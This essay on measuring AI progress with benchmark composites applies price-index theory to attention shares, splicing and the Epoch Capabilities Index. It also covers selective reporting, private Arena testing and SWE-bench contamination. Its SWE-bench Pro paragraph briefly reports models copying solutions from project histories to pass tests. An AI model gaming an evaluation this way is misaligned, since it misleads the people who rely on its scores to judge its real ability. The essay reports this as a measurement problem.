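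Neither of the original cases fits equal slopes. The log-odds gains in the easy-led case are 1.79 and 0.46, so a single capability could explain them only if the easy benchmark's slope were 3.9 times the other's. If the slopes differ, the average gain is the change in capability multiplied by the weighted average slope, so it rises when attention moves to a steeper benchmark. Dividing each gain by its benchmark's slope corrects this, but two scores per benchmark are too few to estimate the slopes, because a large gain could come from either a steep slope or unusually fast improvement in the skill being tested.

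Attention can also affect the estimate of capability itself. Scores never fit the formula perfectly, and Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight in the fit. If evaluators keep creating tests of the same easy skill, the estimate will increasingly reflect that skill, even though nobody has assigned it a weight.

### Is the shift of attention a form of substitution?

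The arithmetic of the easy-led case looks like the familiar argument against a fixed basket, but the implied prices, in attention per point, show that the behaviour behind it is different.

| Easy-led case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Implied price, easy benchmark | 50% ÷ 40 = 1.25% | 80% ÷ 80 = 1% |
| Implied price, hard benchmark | 50% ÷ 10 = 5% | 20% ÷ 15 = 1.33% |
| Easy price ÷ hard price | 0.25 | 0.75 |
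| Easy score ÷ hard score | 4 | 5.33 |

The price of a point on the easy benchmark has tripled relative to a point on the hard one, yet the "buyer" has taken relatively more easy points. The household did the reverse with its apples. A buyer with fixed, homothetic tastes never takes relatively more of a good whose relative price has risen, so the easy-led case looks like the apple craze, a change of tastes.

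The indices lead to the same conclusion. If a buyer has fixed, homothetic tastes, the Paasche index can't be higher than the Laspeyres index, but in the easy-led case it is 1.875 against 1.75. For any set of benchmarks, if the Laspeyres index of scores shows less growth than the Fisher index, the attention shares cannot have come from such a buyer. Substitution makes a fixed basket of quantities overstate growth, as it did for computers in US output before the 1996 change in how GDP was calculated, so it can't explain an understatement.

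Evaluators with fixed but non-homothetic tastes could in principle give a larger share of attention to easy tests as scores rise, just as some households spend a larger share of their budget on restaurants as they grow richer. There is no obvious reason why evaluators would do this, and the standard argument for the Fisher index would not cover such tastes.

The hard-led case does pass the test. The relative price of an easy point rises from 0.11 to 1.26 and the easy benchmark's relative score falls from 9 to 3.2, which is how a buyer with fixed tastes and a modest willingness to substitute would respond. But passing the test doesn't show that substitution took place. The relative score fell because the model got better at hard problems, not because anyone chose to buy fewer easy points.

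### Measuring progress when tastes change

Economists disagree about what to do when tastes change. Redding and Weinstein (2020), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indices with Taste Shocks*, treat a stronger taste for a product like a lower price. If a shopper comes to like a brand of coffee twice as much at the same price, each unit of enjoyment costs half as much. An ordinary index leaves out this saving, and it also leaves out the loss on products that have gone out of favour. The two errors don't cancel, because the products that people have come to like gain spending share and therefore weight, so the index overstates the rise in the cost of living.

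Redding and Weinstein estimated that this error averaged 0.4 percentage points a year, using the barcodes that about 55,000 American households a year scanned between 2004 and 2014. As a check that their estimated changes in taste were more than statistical noise, they compared them with a marketing firm's survey of how consumers saw each brand and found a strong relationship. Chaining does not remove the error, because each link still combines spending shares that reflect the new tastes with prices that do not. The Törnqvist index has the same problem even though it is superlative.

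Shares of spending show whether people like coffee more relative to tea, but not whether they like both more than they used to. Redding and Weinstein therefore have to assume that the average strength of taste, measured by a geometric mean across products, stays constant. Kurtzon (2022), in *The Problem with Normalizing Preferences that Change in a Cost-of-Living Index*, objects that other averages fit the data equally well and can produce almost any index. Kurtzon, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, applied several of them to sales from large grocery and drug chains. For the year to the last quarter of 2009, they gave price changes ranging from a fall of 14 percent to no change. One choice of weights reproduced the ordinary index exactly, so under that choice the ordinary index has no error to correct.

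The objection is even more damaging for benchmarks. Suppose the easy-led attention shares came from a buyer with an elasticity of substitution σ of 4, which means that a 1 percent rise in one benchmark's relative price reduces its relative quantity by about 4 percent. If the buyer's taste for one benchmark has not changed, Redding and Weinstein's formula gives total growth as

Growth = 1 ÷ [price relative × (share relative)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))]

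If the taste for the easy benchmark is held constant, the index grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 × 1.6^(1/3)), or 1.07. If the taste for the hard one is held constant, the factor is 1 ÷ (0.267 × 0.4^(1/3)), or 5.09. Redding and Weinstein's assumption gives the geometric mean of the two, 2.33. The same four scores and four attention shares are therefore consistent with growth of 7 percent, 133 percent or 409 percent, and they give no basis for choosing among these figures.

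Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, avoid this problem by fixing one set of tastes and using it to judge both periods. They don't compare a person's satisfaction under old tastes with their satisfaction under new ones, since no choice the person makes could reveal how the two compare. They prefer to use the latest tastes, arguing that people ask about the cost of living in order to make decisions now.

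Baqaee and Burstein illustrate the difference with US productivity. Industries with slow productivity growth, such as many services, have taken a growing share of the economy. Official figures show that productivity rose by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014. It would have risen by 78 percent if every industry had kept its 1947 share. If the shift came entirely from changing tastes and rising incomes, judging the whole period by the latest tastes would reduce the rise to 47 percent. The official figure of 60 percent lies between the other two because it reflects changes in demand only as they happen.

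Baqaee and Burstein's result for consumer prices has the opposite sign to Redding and Weinstein's. Using data on non-durable goods from 2004 to 2019, they found that standard indices understated inflation by 4.3 percentage points over the whole period. Both studies use Nielsen data on consumer goods, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat tastes. Redding and Weinstein count a stronger taste as a gain in itself, while Baqaee and Burstein hold tastes fixed and measure only the effect of price changes. Anyone who wants to correct an AI composite for "changed tastes" would first have to choose between these two approaches.

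For benchmarks, Baqaee and Burstein's question is much the more sensible one. Nobody would say that a model had improved because evaluators had grown fonder of an easy test. The question becomes how much the scores improved according to one stated set of values. The simplest such standard belongs to an evaluator who always divides attention in the same proportions, for whom growth is a geometric mean of the score relatives:

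| Values applied to both periods | Easy-led case | Hard-led case |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares, 50/50 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| New shares, 80/20 | 1.89 | 1.30 |

These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Using any other value would require estimating how readily evaluators trade one skill for another, which cannot be done from attention shares alone.

The right row depends on why attention moved. If users now do more of the work that the easy benchmark represents, the new shares are the better guide to how much the models have improved for them. The 50/50 basket then understates growth in the easy-led case and overstates it in the hard-led case. But an evaluator may have moved to the easy test because it costs less to run, or a developer because the scores look better in an announcement. Neither reason makes the easy skill more valuable, so the old shares remain the right standard.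 In the easy-led case, the Laspeyres index of 1.75 is then closer to the correct value of 1.73 than the Fisher index of 1.81 is.

Consumer price statistics offer some support for holding other circumstances constant. The National Academies' *Foundations for Price and Cost-of-Living Indexes* finds strong arguments for a "conditional" cost-of-living index, which measures the effect of prices while holding constant everything else that affects people's lives. Such an index is closer to a fixed-basket index than the pure theory would suggest.

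### The case for chaining anyway

Even if all of this is right, there is still a good case for the chained index. Nobody knows exactly why attention moved, and the true standard may well have changed partway. Baqaee and Burstein show that when changes are fairly small, a chained index is approximately the average of two legitimate answers, one using the old tastes and one using the new. In the easy-led case, the geometric mean of 1.73 and 1.89 is 1.81, the same as the Fisher index to two decimals. The chained index also requires only the observed scores and shares, whereas with a fixed standard someone has to choose the standard and, in general, estimate an elasticity.

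In practice, a compiler can't keep the old basket for long when benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so it has to link the old basket to a new one. Linking often keeps the changes in scores and shares within each link small, which makes the choice of formula matter less. On this view, the midpoint is a reasonable compromise between the old standard, which is outdated, and the new one, which nobody has yet justified.

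But the chained index is only near the midpoint if scores and attention change together. If the model improves while attention is still divided 50/50, and attention moves afterwards, the index grows by 73 percent in the first link and not at all in the second. If attention moves before the model improves, the index grows by 89 percent. The starting scores, final scores and attention shares are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the order of the changes.

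This is a general weakness of chaining. Baqaee and Burstein warn that when tastes change, chained consumption can differ between two dates even if every price and quantity is the same on both. Reddy and Plener prove a corresponding result for the Divisia index, which is a chain with infinitely short links. The index is independent of the route between two dates if and only if a single fixed standard underlies it. Linking more often therefore doesn't solve the problem.

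The developers whose models the index measures also partly control when a benchmark gets attention. A developer that expects rapid gains on an easy benchmark can promote it before releasing its model, giving those gains more weight in the chain. Linking would still prevent the developer from raising the index just by choosing a test with higher scores, but the developer could influence which improvements count most.

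## Do evaluators and developers in fact move to easier benchmarks?

The easy-led and hard-led cases both assume that attention moves to the easier benchmark. Whether it does may depend on who chooses the benchmarks: developers announcing models, companies compiling composites, or academics publishing evaluations. Here, one benchmark is easier than another if the same model scores higher on it. A benchmark can also become easier while everyone keeps using it, for example because its answers have leaked.

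### What developers report at launch

Developers of the leading models have mostly dropped easy benchmarks and taken up hard ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares published results for Indian models with those for the world's leading models. Several leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 were similarly close to the maximum. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported results on neither test. In recent launch reports, developers favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The Indian models scored best on the two older tests, so developers who are catching up have a reason to keep reporting results on them.

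Launch tables don't show why a benchmark is missing, and according to the same study, a developer may omit one for strategic reasons or to save money. Dropping a saturated benchmark does readers little harm, but it would be more misleading to run a hard benchmark and leave out a bad score.

Outsiders can't count omissions of that kind, because most possible results are missing anyway. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which covered only 7.6 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A missing score may mean that the developer never ran the test or that it hid the result. A partial safeguard is to count only benchmarks that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) kept those that appeared in at least two of five launch reports.

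Published scores are also hard to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of them. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5 percent. Different test settings can move a score either way, so these differences don't show that developers exaggerate, but readers usually can't find out what the settings were. Independent checks of leading models arrive weeks or months after launch, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026).

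In economic theory, if buyers know that every seller has a test result, the seller with the best one publishes it. Buyers then think less of the rest, so the next best publishes too, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that this process often stops early. For example, makers of less healthy foods often leave off voluntary nutrition labels. The process is even more likely to stop early for AI, because buyers don't know which tests a developer has run.

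Ho and colleagues came closest to testing directly for selective reporting. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten that none of the eight had reported, all created in 2024 or later, and estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the same benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the result could easily be chance.

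This is some evidence against a large distortion, but the test is weak. With only 19 benchmarks, it could miss a moderate effect. It also classifies whole benchmarks rather than individual results. If a developer published a GPQA Diamond score for one model and hid a bad score for the next, GPQA Diamond would still count as reported.

Developers can also choose which version of a model to test on each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. Reporting the better score on each test gives an average of 80, although each version averages 70. No index formula can correct this, because the scores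 come from different versions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and then published a rating for only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

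Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. Each rating contains random error because it rests on a limited number of votes, so a developer that picks the highest of several ratings will tend to pick one that is too high by chance. To see how much this matters, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

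LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical models overlap. They do, at roughly 20 points either side, but a developer allowed to choose between the two ratings would still choose 1069. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage from a lucky rating shrinks towards zero as visitors keep voting after the model's release. It estimates that 50 private tests initially add about 11 points to a rating based on 3,000 votes.

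The critics' simulation produced much larger gains, but it is less convincing. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena also points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

New votes remove the luck but not the real differences between versions. A developer with 27 versions can release the one whose style the voters like best, and its rating will stay high. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies had ignored the main problem, that companies could withdraw their worse results without anyone seeing them.

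Private testing exaggerates progress if developers do more of it over time. A developer that tests 27 versions of every generation gets a similar advantage each time, so its ratings are too high but their growth is about right. If it tests one version this year and 27 the next, its ratings rise faster than its models improve.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden versions it would take to undermine a published lead. The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies offer few extra chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related versions gave a developer the same advantage as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They then examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark accuracy. In 391 cases, the lead was not statistically significant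 even if the developer had tested only one version. Sampling error alone therefore makes the order of neighbouring models doubtful. Models' gains over several years are much larger than these leads, so hidden selection and sampling error cast less doubt on the long-run trend.

### Convenience for evaluators and academics

Independent evaluators have no model to sell, but their budgets are limited. A full run of an AI agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). The paper also describes "silent subsetting", in which researchers run part of a benchmark and report the result as if they had run all of it. Someone who skips the longest tasks to save money will probably skip many of the hardest ones too, which makes the benchmark easier without changing its name. The audit covers only twelve papers,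 too few to show how common silent subsetting is.

Evaluators who want convenience favour tests that a computer can mark, but some of those tests are very hard to pass. Ho and colleagues explain that Epoch AI requires the benchmarks it runs itself to be easy to run. The five on its list at the time included MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, but also FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics tests available.

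Habit also keeps old tests in use. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites interviews by the newsroom The Markup, which found that many widely used benchmarks are years old. Old benchmarks tend to be easy for new models, so a researcher who never changes tests ends up using easy ones. This leads to saturation, but the researcher has kept the same tests rather than switched to easier ones. Compilers of composite benchmarks have less reason to keep old tests, and Artificial Analysis mostly moved to harder ones in 2026.

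Academics also tend to test outdated models, though this isn't evidence that they move to easier benchmarks, since it concerns only which models they test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and measured how far those models were behind the best one available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

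Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may explain some of the difference, or researchers who record dates may be more likely to use recent models.

The median gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. This makes AI's improvement look slower than it is, whereas a constant gap would only make AI look less capable than it is at any given time. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't investigate why researchers chose the models they did, but mention publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons.

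### Benchmarks that become easier under the same name

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can become easier without anyone replacing it. It consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier set and removed those they considered unfair. Developers came to report their scores on it routinely when they announced new models.

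In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the hidden tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't ask for.

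About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that passed all the others would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which left little room to improve without passing flawed problems.

The other reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers use public code as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material over 15 rounds. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

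Flawed tests lower scores, while leaked answers raise them, partly by helping models pass the flawed tests. One problem required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter appeared in a later version of the software. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, although OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory.

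A simple formula shows the effect on measured progress. Let R be the share of problems a model can really solve, and m the share whose answers it has memorised. If it is equally likely to have memorised easy and hard problems, then:

Measured score = R + m × (1 − R)

Suppose real ability rises from 60 to 65 percent while the share of memorised questions rises from zero to 20 percent. The measured score rises from 60 to 72 percent, so a real gain of 5 points looks like a gain of 12. The basket overstates progress even though its contents haven't changed. A saturated benchmark that hasn't leaked understates progress instead.

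Developers can produce a similar effect by training models for a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When the Arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings based on human votes. But ArenaHard is more relevant than those ratings to a composite made of fixed tests.

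OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It was much harder at first, but the top score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If 30 percent are broken, even a model that solved every sound problem would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3 percent. Some of the broken problems have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

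OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks its competitors report, but it published examples that readers can check. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it keeps the page online. OpenAI moved to a harder test to give scores more room to rise and to avoid leaked answers, but within months the new test had similar defects.

### Harder tests and stricter judges

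Saturation gives evaluators a continuing reason to look for harder tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The latter study also tries an alternative to replacing saturated benchmarks, which is to use the transcripts they still produce. Transcripts record how a model reached each answer, so they can show that one model solved a problem directly while another solved it after several mistakes.

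The researchers used only correct solutions to problems that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers estimated each new model's capability from the judge's verdicts. They checked these estimates against the models' results on harder problems withheld from the judge. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than with a baseline that used only scores.

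That baseline is easy to beat. Since every model has a perfect score on the chosen problems, the baseline assumes that each new model is exactly as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. Extending the recent trend would have been a more demanding comparison.

The method also did badly in some earlier periods. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, judging pairs of transcripts was no better than the baseline in four of ten periods. Developers of closed models often hide the models' reasoning, and removing it from the transcripts made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. For now, judging transcripts is a promising supplement to new benchmarks, but it may understate progress when a new kind of model appears.

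Human judges have become stricter even when the models stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only contests between fixed model versions. Voters can declare both answers bad, and for the same pair of models, the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most votes were cast.

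The change also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, so it didn't come only from new people joining. It persisted after they adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the requests. But they had only labels for the requests, not the text, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed.

Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Yet a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical model from the earlier one. An index based on how often people find AI answers acceptable would have shown no progress over those 15 months, while one based on direct comparisons would have shown a great deal.

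### The direction of the shift

There is little evidence that leading developers or compilers replace hard benchmarks with easier ones. Scores are inflated mainly by leaks, training aimed at a test and selecting favourable results, all of which can happen even when the basket of benchmarks stays the same.

| Who or what | Direction | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Towards harder benchmarks in launch reports | Results they obtained but didn't publish |
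| Developers catching up | Some still report older, easier benchmarks | Whether they choose them for the higher scores |
| Compilers | Mostly towards harder benchmarks | How far cost affects their choices |
| Academics | Continued use of old benchmarks | How the difficulty of their chosen tests has changed |
| Human voters | Towards stricter standards | Votes after August 2024 |
| Widely used public benchmarks | Easier when answers leak | How many points leaks add to each score |

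Developers could fill the most important gap by announcing which benchmarks they plan to run and then reporting every result. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. Reuel and colleagues looked for links to such plans in the records of 635 AI benchmarks and found none.

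## How can old and new benchmarks be joined on one scale?

When compilers keep moving to harder tests, they have to join scores from different benchmarks to measure several years of progress. Price statisticians use a splice, which multiplies one series by a ratio so that it equals another at the point where they join. Educational testers use an item response model, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty. Both methods need some models with scores on both the old and new tests.

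### Splicing two baskets

When Artificial Analysis changed the basket of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50. If these are one model's scores on the two baskets, the splice factor is:

Factor = old score ÷ new score = 73 ÷ 50 = 1.46

The compiler multiplies every later score by 1.46. The leading model stays at 73 on the day of the change, and a later model that scores 61 on the new basket gets 89 in the linked series. Any score above 68 on the new basket becomes more than 100, so the linked series is no longer a percentage.

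A weaker model would give a different factor. If it scored 40 on the old basket and 20 on the new one, its factor would be 2, which would raise the leading model's score from 73 to 100. Using 1.46 instead would lower the weaker model's score from 40 to 29.

A straight line through two models' scores works better than a splice through one. In the June change, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 61 to 56 and Kimi K2.6 from 54 to 43. A line through these two points predicts that GPT-5.5, which had scored 60, would fall to 54, and it actually fell to 55. This was an easy test because GPT-5.5's old score was so close to Opus 4.8's. A splice through Opus 4.8 alone would have predicted 50 for Kimi, seven points too high.

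No such line fits the September change, when DeepSeek V4 Pro went from one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna to two points behind. A conversion that always turns a higher old score into a higher new score can't reverse the order of two models. The two baskets measured partly different skills, which no splice can correct for.

### New goods and new benchmarks

A compiler can also splice benchmark by benchmary, using score relatives. This fails when older models score zero on a new benchmark, because the relative would require dividing by zero. Scores just above zero give unstable relatives, because one more problem solved by the older model can halve the result. On a test with 70 problems, a later model that solves eight has improved eightfold on a model that solved one (1.4 percent) but fourfold on a model that solved two (2.9 percent).

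Price indices have the same difficulty when a product first goes on sale, because it has no earlier price. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, traces one remedy to the economists Julius Lehr and Alfred Marshall in the 1880s. Each link in a chain covers only the products on sale in both of the periods it compares, and a new product joins at the next link. In an AI index built this way, a benchmark on which the best model first scores above zero this year would start to count next year. The remedy is simple, but it leaves out the gain from the product or ability becoming available in the first place.

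That gain can be large. Suppose the household from the fruit example could at first buy only grapes, and bought twenty pounds for $20. Apples then become available at $1 a pound, the same price as grapes. A matched index covers only grapes, so it shows no change in the cost of living. But with the tastes assumed earlier, the household can now reach its old standard of living for $11.55, or 42 percent less.

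In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested replacing the missing price with a reservation price, the lowest price at which the buyer would buy none. For this household, the reservation price of apples is $5 when grapes cost $1. With $5 as the earlier price, the Laspeyres index is 1.00, the Paasche index is 0.33 and the Fisher index is 0.58, which matches the 42 percent fall exactly. Finding the reservation price of a real product requires first estimating buyers' tastes. Diewert calls this an "impossible mission" in one standard approach and sees no consensus on what to do instead.

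### A chain that doesn't return to its start

Repeated splicing has another weakness, called chain drift. Suppose the household eats ten pounds of apples and ten pounds of grapes every week. Apples go on sale in the second week, so the household buys enough for two weeks and none in the third. Grapes stay at $1 throughout.

| Week | Apple price | Apples bought | Grapes bought | Fisher link | Chained index |
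|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | | 100 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.71 | 71 |
| 3 | $1.00 | 0 | 10 | 1.22 | 87 |
| 4 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 87 |

Prices and purchases in week 4 are the same as in week 1, yet the chained index is 13 percent lower. The index gives the price cut more weight than the later price rise because the household stocks up on apples during the sale and buys none when the price returns to normal. After twelve such cycles, the index would have fallen by 82 percent with no lasting change in any price.

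AI scores rarely go through a cycle like this, but splices between baskets can drift in the same way. Suppose Artificial Analysis had spliced version 4.0 of its index to version 4.1 through Claude Opus 4.8, and later returned to version 4.0 through Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.8 scores 61 on version 4.0 and 56 on version 4.1, so the first splice multiplies version 4.1 scores by 61 ÷ 56, which puts Kimi at 46.8. Kimi scores 54 on version 4.0, so the second splice multiplies version 4.0 scores by 46.8 ÷ 54, or 0.87. Opus 4.8 would fall from 61 to 53, although neither the model nor the tests had changed.

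### Indices that don't depend on the route

An index is transitive if a direct comparison of two periods always gives the same answer as a comparison through a third:

Index from 1 to 3 = (index from 1 to 2) × (index from 2 to 3)

The Fisher index fails this test, though it passes every other standard test on Diewert's list for comparing two periods. One way to make it transitive is GEKS, a method named after the initials of the statisticians associated with it. To compare two weeks, GEKS links them through each week in the data in turn, using direct Fisher indices, and takes the geometric mean of the results. In the apple example, every route from week 1 to week 4 gives exactly 1.00, so the drift disappears.

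However, GEKS shows a 4 percent fall in prices between weeks 1 and 3, even though prices are identical in both weeks. The route through the sale gives 0.87 and the other three routes give 1.00, for a mean of 0.96. Diewert lists this failure among the method's defects.

Adding a week of data also changes the GEKS results for earlier weeks. In 2011 Ivancic, Diewert and Fox proposed a remedy for scanner data, the sales records from shop checkouts. Their method applies GEKS to a moving window of about a year and uses only the latest month's change to extend the published index. Earlier figures then don't change, although joining the windows can bring back a little drift.

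Diewert prefers to link each period to the one it most resembles, even if the two are far apart in time. In the apple example, this would link week 4 directly to week 1. When Diewert applied the method to 15 categories of US consumption from 2000 to 2025, the best links joined each year to the next. The resulting chained Fisher index shows real consumption growing by 81 percent. GEKS gives 84 percent, and a direct Fisher comparison of 2000 with 2025 gives 87 percent. Diewert warns that linking similar periods can still cause drift when some goods have frequent sales and others have smooth trends.

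An index is transitive if a fixed formula gives each period its own level, because every comparison then uses the same set of levels. An item response model does this for AI systems by giving each one a single number for its capability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same formula as the earlier single-capability example:

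Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. To show the effect of the slope, Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
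| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

The formula can also compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80 percent on the old one. Model B scores 95 percent on the old one and 20 percent on the new one. Model C scores 60 percent on the new one. Dividing the differences in log-odds by the slope puts B 15.6 points above A and C 17.9 points above B, so C is 33.5 points above A.

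The formula also handles a new benchmark that is too hard for older models. Model A's expected score on the new test is only 5 percent, and its actual score might be zero. Epoch AI changes zeros to 0.1 percent before fitting the formula, because its probability distribution for scores can't produce exactly 0 or 100 percent. Model A's position still depends mainly on the old test. Difficulty thus serves a similar purpose to Hicks's reservation price, because it is finite even when no model has solved a single problem.

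Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, using a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values for a model's capability, with an interval that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power.

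The method allows actual scores to vary around the expected score, but less near 0 and 100 percent, where there is less room. With μ for the expected score and σ for the benchmark's noise:

Standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50 percent, it falls to 6 points at 90 percent. The amount of noise can differ between benchmarks, so noisier benchmarks have less influence.

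A model qualifies for the ECI if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent after rescaling every benchmark to run from 0 to 1. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 100 percent. This rule excludes models whose scores mostly show only that the tests were far too easy or too hard for them.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale with two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because their scores are fixed, these two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

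### Tests of the method

Ho and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, instead of the Bayesian method. They set the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

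The results did not depend much on which benchmarks were included. Ho and colleagues recalculated the leading models' annual progress 100 times, leaving out a random group of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the scale changed the estimates only slightly. Accepting models with fewer scores produced similar estimates overall but more outliers. Leaving out benchmarks at random can't reveal a fault that most of them share, such as too much emphasis on mathematics.

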